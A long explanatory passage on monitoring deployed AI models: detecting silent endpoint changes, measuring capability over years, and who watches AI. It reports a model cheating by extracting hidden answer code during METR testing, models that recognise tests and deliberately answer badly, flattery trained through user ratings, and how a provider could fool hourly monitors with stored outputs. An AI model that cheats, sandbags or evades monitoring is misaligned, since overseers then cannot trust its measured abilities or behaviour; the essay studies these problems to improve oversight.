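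That trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also judged such trials partly by the same kind of ratings, so a version that flattered users to win their approval would have done well in both training and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Outsiders who tested ChatGPT once a week could have missed the whole episode.

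### Faults in serving Claude

The three faults that degraded Claude models in 2025 lasted longer. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how they overlapped. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to a peak of 16% on 31 August.

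On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. On the same day Anthropic deployed code that exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the software sometimes ignored the most probable token. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

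Users were the first to notice that Claude's answers had got worse. By late August developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic thanked them in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the first two faults.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still reach the right final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

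An outsider with a good test might still have missed the problem by testing the wrong service. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. But on Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Claude Code was also at the centre of the best documented case of 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three changes:

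| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic told users about the first change in a message inside the program. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it did so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set.

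Users again complained before Anthropic could find a cause. The company began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them, and the third change went out between those dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on.

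Claude Code was requesting less reasoning from the model and sometimes sending it less of the conversation, but the model behind the endpoint was the same. Someone monitoring the endpoint would not have detected either change, so outsiders who want to know what users experience also have to test the finished product.

Users collectively try far more tasks than any test covers. But they seldom keep a baseline, and they may complain when nothing has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the 2023 complaints, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. The two Anthropic cases are well documented because the company found a cause, so nobody can tell from them how many other waves of complaints were false alarms.

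### Rescoring a fixed set of questions

The simplest formal method is to repeat a test. The monitor chooses questions with known answers, fixes the settings, records the score, and later asks the same questions in the same words. Chen and colleagues did this with a setting that makes the choice of tokens nearly predictable.

They also recorded the length of each answer and how often the final answers differed between the two versions. A model's score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in both March and June, but ten that it used to get right are now wrong and ten others are now right. At least 20 answers have changed. In a math task about counting "happy numbers", 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June.

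This method's great advantage is that people can understand the result. If a model used to answer 90% of a set of medical questions correctly and now answers 70%, a hospital knows it has a problem. The method's main drawback is cost. A project called DailyBench ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day for about $5 a day, and its developer gave up after 40 days. A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful once models get nearly all of them right, which is an even bigger problem for measuring progress across model generations.

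### Comparing two samples of answers

Outsiders can also detect a change without knowing which answers are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from an endpoint with a reference sample. If the model's weights are public, the monitor can run them to produce the reference. Otherwise, the reference has to be an earlier sample from the same endpoint.

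Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short piece of text from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. Each answer was up to 50 tokens long. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. Then they calculated

D = (average matches within sample 1) + (average matches within sample 2) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

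If both samples come from the same model, answers should match as often between the samples as within them, so D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the first sample match at 12 positions on average, two from the second match at 14, and an answer from each sample match at 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8.

The monitor can use a permutation test to check whether 8 is more than chance would produce. It mixes all the answers for each prompt, splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 8 or more, the monitor concludes that the two models differ.

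In trials with known changes, the test's median chance of detecting them was 77.4%. It could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, because fine-tuning on one subject also affects answers on others. The test was much less likely to detect a change when the only difference was storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

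Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine providers offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each check cost less than $1.

Other researchers have since used the test on "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered both maths and science questions detectably differently from the official versions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the comparison covers only the prompts in the sample.

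### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

A single answer reveals which token the software picked but not how close the others came. Log probabilities supply that missing information. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. They repeat this many times, average each token's log probability before and after a given moment, and calculate

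S = average, over all the tokens, of the size of the change in each token's mean log probability

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period:

| | Token A, before | Token A, after | Token B, before | Token B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | −1.02 | −1.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Request 2 | −0.98 | −1.07 | −2.28 | −2.18 |
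| Request 3 | −1.01 | −1.09 | −2.32 | −2.22 |
| Request 4 | −0.99 | −1.06 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Mean | −1.00 | −1.08 | −2.30 | −2.20 |

The means have moved by 0.08 and 0.10, so S is 0.09. There are 70 ways to divide eight requests into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.09, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so it counts as a change.

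Token A's probability has fallen only from 36.8% to 34.0%. Someone who only counted how often A appeared in the output would need more than 6,000 answers from each period for a 90% chance of detecting that fall.

To compare the methods fairly, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured each method's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

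| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions, rescored | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two samples of text, compared | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are for one round of requests an hour at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A full test compares ten rounds with ten others. The difference in accuracy between log probabilities and algebra questions could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, but using log probabilities costs less than 1/2,000 as much.

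Log probabilities also detected smaller changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in about 1,000, whereas the algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 was deleted, and the text comparison only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Four months of hourly checks

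Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, though they followed each endpoint for less than three months on average. A 5% false-alarm limit would have been too loose for hourly tests, because an unchanged endpoint would have produced more than one false alarm a day on average.

They compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them and raised an alarm only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average for that endpoint. An average shift of 1.0 in the log probabilities means that the probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

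This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Chutes had 11, Fireworks 9, Nebius 7, Lambda 6, Azure 2, and Crusoe and xAI one each. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. Two of the 37 were repeats, because the same change appeared at both the free and paid endpoints for a model.

The survey found no suspected changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation, when the average rate would have produced about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints had fewer large, sudden changes than most. The invented example above, with an S of 0.09, would not have come close to triggering an alarm. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the survey's rule would have missed many changes of that size.

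No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The alarm rule was so strict that few of the 37 suspected changes are likely to be random noise, but nobody outside these companies knows what happened in any of them.

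### Detection without log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they look for prompts where the two likeliest tokens are almost exactly tied. When an endpoint is set to always choose the likeliest token, most prompts get the same reply every time, but at a near-tie, tiny rounding differences determine which token it chooses, so the reply varies between two. A small change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and one of the two replies stops appearing.

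To find such prompts, they send many short ones three times each and keep those that get differing replies. They send each of these 50 times to establish a baseline, then three times at every check. A prompt with two equally likely replies will get the same reply all three times in a quarter of checks, so one prompt isn't enough. With five prompts, the chance that all of them do this in the same check is about one in a thousand.

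In the laboratory, hourly checks of this kind had an AUC of 0.90 and would cost $2.20 a year. The closest alternative that also used only the text of the answers had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67. The method didn't work for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints tested, because they had no suitable prompts.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. Public records confirm one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The daily checks detected this change without using the changelog.

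Leshin and colleagues also use only the text of the answers. Every few hours, their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and compares the replies with a baseline, and a public website shows the results. In November 2025, it found no changes in the Kimi K2 model at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, while nearly every check at DeepInfra, another provider, set off an alarm. In December it flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

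### Harmless alarms and missed faults

Parasail's customers may never have noticed the switch. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability survey was probably trivial too, because the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Their method can't distinguish such changes from damage to the model, so they suggest using it as a cheap first alarm that prompts closer investigation.

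Another approach is to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks a system's error rate and ignores any increase smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The method is designed for changes in the questions a system receives, but the same rule could catch a change in the system itself.

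It can be slow, though, because it uses the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a system makes errors 10% of the time for 100 days, then 30% of the time, and the tolerated increase is 5 percentage points. The average will not pass 15% until 34 days after the change, and allowing for uncertainty would delay detection further.

Monitoring can also miss a harmful change that the chosen prompts don't trigger. New weights affect almost every answer, so even the prompt "x" can reveal them. But a new safety filter may affect only questions about medicines or weapons, so sending "x" every hour would never trigger it. A monitor that checks only the first token also can't detect that answers now stop too early. Xie recommends separate alarms for several kinds of behaviour, including refusals, false statements and unfair treatment. However, someone has to think of each kind in advance, and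 OpenAI, for example, had not thought to require a test for flattery.

Monitors can also discard evidence of a change. Software that scores multiple-choice answers might reject a reply as an error because it contains stray Thai characters, much as NASA's program flagged accurate ozone readings because they were unusually low. The share of unreadable replies is therefore worth recording alongside the score.

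Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Even at the 16% peak, a shift of 1.0 in the affected log probabilities would have moved the daily average by only 0.16, far below the survey's threshold.

The survey's alarm rule could miss gradual drift because it compares each day only with the day before. If log probabilities moved by 0.05 a day in the same direction, they would shift by 2.0 in 40 days, twice the change needed for an alarm, but each comparison would show a change of only 0.05. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this would cause many false alarms.

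It is better to compare new readings with an old baseline as well as with yesterday's. Leshin and colleagues do this and add up the evidence from successive checks. When they slightly reduced the randomness of a model's answers, no single check was conclusive, but the monitor raised an alarm at the 18th. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM, which also accumulates small deviations.

A provider could deliberately defeat some of these methods, for example by recognising a lone "x" that arrives every hour and returning stored log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistent answers elsewhere might expose it and the scandal would be worse than an undisclosed update. A provider can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output,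 so anyone who wanted only one token had to pay for 16.

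## How can AI capability be measured on one scale for years?

An AI test works only over a limited range, whereas a thermometer that works at 10°C also works at 30°C and can follow the temperature for decades. If a model already answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, the test is saturated. A far better model can gain at most two points, and the last two questions may have mistakes in the answer key. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares standard tests, or benchmarks, to sensors with a narrow range. Test designers can widen the range by mixing easy and hard questions, but then each level has few questions and the results are noisier.

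Evaluators therefore keep replacing their tests, while companies keep withdrawing their models, as happened with Facchini's bias audit. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can run newer tests on it, which leaves the same kind of break in the record as when a monitoring station changes instruments without running the old and new ones side by side.

Even on a test that never saturated, equal gains in score might not mean equal gains in capability. One degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. People can still rank models on such a test, but they can't easily say that progress has doubled in speed.

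### Human hours as the unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon isn't how long a model spends working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

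chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and b that fit the results best. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, for example, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

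In March 2025, the longest horizon of any public model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A chart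 of time horizons could show a burst of progress as models passed through the easier range, even if they were improving at a constant rate.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with the nitrogen in Keeling's reference gases, the error shifts the level much more than the trend. At the current rate, the horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months.

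If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. The most recent horizons would then be too low, which would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Running out of tasks that models fail

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the model's time horizon. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set, but it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

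Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. For this reason or similar ones, most of the human times in METR's November set are estimates, so the unit of measurement has become less certain as the readings have grown longer.

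Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new task in which models design AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff grade the designs. None was good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The grades show an improvement, but nobody can convert them into hours or calculate a doubling time from them, because they have no unit and METR has only a few tasks like this.

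Models also cheat. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the horizon of an OpenAI model in June 2026. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may also be wrong, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

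### Joining tests through shared models

According to its *Overview*, the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks so that people can compare models across periods in which any single benchmark would saturate. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from how well various models do on it, not from how long people take.

The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different papers:

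expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two from a score:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1.

| | Older test | Newer test |
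|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Withdrawn before the test existed |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

Suppose A's capability is 130. A scored 50% on the older test, so that test's difficulty is also 130. B scored 88% on the same test, which puts B 20 points higher, at 150. B's 27% on the newer test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 160. C's 73% on the newer test puts it 10 points above the difficulty, at 170. C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although they never took the same test.

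The older test alone could not have measured how good C is, because C would have scored about 98% on it and a model 10 points better would have scored about 99%.

This calculation depends entirely on B. If B had seen some of the older test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored only 73%, its capability would be 140, the newer test's difficulty 150 and C's capability 160. One inflated score would have raised every later figure by 10 points. In the real index, many models link the tests, which limits the effect of one bad score. Epoch AI also excludes any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about capability. It must also estimate each test's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on a test called ARC-AGI and about 35 on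 another called WeirdML.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says in its *FAQ* that it may revisit those points. It also warns there that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. Anyone watching for a dangerous skill in one area would therefore need the individual test results as well as the index.

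### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the two main results so far.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Stronger security controls |
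| Way in | Planted by the designers | None planted deliberately |
| AISI first reported a success | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Successful models | Claude Mythos Preview was the first | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

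That failure is stronger evidence of progress than the difference between the April and December results. The two networks differ in several ways, and there is no common unit for measuring their difficulty, so nobody can say how much harder Zero Energy is. But AISI ran both older and newer models on Zero Energy, and the success rate went from zero to 100%. The test also saturated immediately, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. We therefore can't tell from their success rates which is better or how much harder a network either could handle.

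Test conditions matter for any later comparison. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is sensible for measuring capability, but the results don't show what the public could do with the models. No defenders tried to stop the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If AISI corrects the error, future models will face a harder test under the same name. To compare them fairly with the Astra models, AISI would have to rerun the Astra models on the corrected network, which it can do only while it still has access to them.

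### Leaked questions, better tools and bigger budgets

Companies train language models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68% instead of 60%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that adds about 3.5 index points. GPT-5 came out roughly 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is 20 points higher, so 3.5 points is more than two months of progress at that rate. This leakage also tends to get worse as a test ages and people discuss its questions online, so it can look like a trend in capability.

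A model's score also depends on its scaffold, METR's term for the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model after trying it on a few practice tasks. This gives the fairest picture of what each model can do at the time. But scaffolds improve, so a model with unchanged weights might score higher next year, and part of the rise in horizons may come from better scaffolds.

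The budget for each run also affects the score. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $168, so a limit of $168 per run would have stopped about half of them early. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Evaluators could hold the budget constant for years, but AI keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed sum buys more work each year. A fixed number of tokens might be too few for newer models that reason at greater length. Publishing scores at several budgets would let readers compare models at the same budget.

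METR doesn't always use the same tasks, either. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a version of a machine-learning research contest, according to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The tasks suited METR's purpose, which was to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but the results don't extend the time-horizon record.

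### Models that recognise a test

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and newer models did this more often than older ones in several evaluations. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In experiments, some models have deliberately answered badly when they had reason to believe a high score would lead to restrictions.

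If newer models recognise tests more often, this can create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, evaluators will measure misbehaviour in 18.2% of tests. If its successor has the same two rates of misbehaviour but recognises 60% of tests, they will measure 9.2%. Measured misbehaviour would roughly halve, although nothing had changed for users.

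Volkswagen did something similar on purpose. Its diesel cars passed official laboratory tests for years because their software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

The first evidence against Volkswagen came from independent research. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a small team at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable analysers in three cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems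 for more than a year before admitting the deception to American regulators in September 2015.

The engineers didn't need to inspect Volkswagen's software, because they measured the same gas under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. This is harder with AI because outsiders can't observe other people's conversations. Real requests to a chatbot also come without an answer key, whereas nitrogen oxides have a unit and a legal limit both on the road and in the laboratory. And a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, while Volkswagen had to write code to do so.

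### Ways to keep the scale comparable

Keeping questions secret is the simplest protection against leaks. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests a model with public weights, it looks for a hosting provider that will not retain the data. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and each run on a company's endpoint sends the questions to someone else's computers. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

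Comparing results from old and new tests shows how much changing the test affects the result, as comparing the two Dobson instruments did at Halley. METR published results from both its original tasks and its January 2026 set. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both sets, but since 2023 it was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the new ones. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. Without results from both sets, someone could easily have mistaken the difference between them for a recent speed-up in AI.

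Evaluators can store a copy of a model with public weights as a reference standard and rerun it whenever they change their scaffold, grader or scoring rules. An old copy can also help reveal leaks, because a model trained before anyone published a set of questions can't have memorised them. If the old model scores about the same on the published questions and a new secret set, but a recent model does much better on the published ones, leakage is a likely reason.

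A reference model needs more care than an iron weight because the software and hardware that run it can change its answers. METR has to find a provider that serves such models stably and correctly. A reference model is also useful only for tests near its own level of ability. An old model that scores zero on a new test will still score zero if the test becomes somewhat easier, so its score won't show the change. Evaluators would therefore have to add a stronger reference model every year or so and keep the old ones.

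Evaluators can also look at ordinary use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

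Such a large gap is good evidence that the test results don't carry over directly to everyday research work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that its horizons don't apply to everything a person could do in the same time. Ordinary use also has no fixed set of questions. As models improve, people probably give them harder work, so the success rate could stay the same while capability rises. And the figures come from the companies themselves, so they aren't independent.

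### Have these records caught anything unforeseen?

They have caught changes that came sooner than people expected. The technology journalist Will Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected its Zero Energy network to hold out "for a lot longer". But AISI built the network to find out when a model could break into it, so only the timing was a surprise.

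Even whether AI progress seems ahead of a forecast can depend on the choice of tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes predicting a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The prediction already looked too low when Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours early that year. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the prediction, but it used a newer and harder set of tasks, so the result can't show whether the prediction was right.

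The records also show progress speeding up. People first noticed this in the time horizons, from only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* describes how the January 2026 tasks supported it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because computers can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

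METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further by using information from inside the company. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, had already proposed using that method to detect rapid acceleration, because some researchers expected AI to speed up its own development.

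The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest thing to an accidental discovery. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, but the runs it might have to reject were more informative than the horizon, much as the flagged ozone readings were in 1984. However, researchers had known for years that AI systems exploit faults in their tests, and OpenAI may already have seen this behaviour.

None of these records seems to have revealed a kind of change that nobody had predicted. They are young, and Halley's ozone record also showed no important trend in its first 20 years. But Halley's observers measured all the ozone overhead, so their record could show a change whatever its cause or season. METR's horizons cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AISI's networks cover hacking, so a new ability in another field could develop without affecting either record.

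## What would an independent monitoring programme for AI need?

Much of what made the carbon dioxide record possible has no equivalent in AI. Anyone can sample the air, and winds mix it so well that a flask filled in Hawaii represents much of a hemisphere. Outsiders can test a model only through an endpoint that a company controls, and testing one endpoint reveals little about the next. Even two customers who request the same model at the same moment may reach different servers, as some users of Claude did in 2025.

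AI models, unlike air, can also change in response to being measured. A company can train a model on the questions in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

People disagree about what counts as harmful behaviour, a problem Keeling did not have with carbon dioxide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes safety tests in which a second AI model judges whether each answer is unsafe under OpenAI's own policies. If OpenAI rewrote those policies, the score could change even if every answer stayed the same.

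Companies often replace a model within a year or two, so nobody is likely to have a 20-year record of one. But faster changes take less time to detect. By the formula for trends, a change eight times as fast takes a quarter as long.

Some companies have models that they use only internally, with no public endpoint. Outsiders can notice such a model only if it does something outside the company, whereas CFC-11 from a secret factory escaped into air that everyone shares.

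### Who watches now

| Who | What they can see | Who pays | Does it run continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Requests, answers, weights and unreleased models | The developers | Yes, but they publish little of it |
| The UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies | Public models, and whatever else companies agree to share | Governments | No, they mostly test one model at a time |
| Academic trackers | Answers from public endpoints | Research grants | For a few months at a time |
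| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | Public models, and some unreleased ones with permission | Mostly donors | No, they usually test a model around its release |
| Incident databases | Harm that somebody has made public | Mostly charities and volunteers | Yes |

Developers can build tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on a set of conversations that was representative of real use and harder than its older set. It published scores on both, so readers could compare them. But it planned to stop publishing scores on the older set, which would end that series for everyone outside the company.

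Government institutes see more than customers do, but only if the companies consent. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe voluntary agreements under which the British and American institutes test models before release. They warn that these agreements depend on goodwill and may bias which companies share the most.

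Academic groups that monitor AI systems can query a public endpoint without anyone's consent, but their funding is short-term. A French public research grant supported the survey of 189 endpoints by Chauvin and colleagues. Such grants usually pay for inventing a method, not for running it for ten years. Keeling had the same problem with the National Science Foundation.

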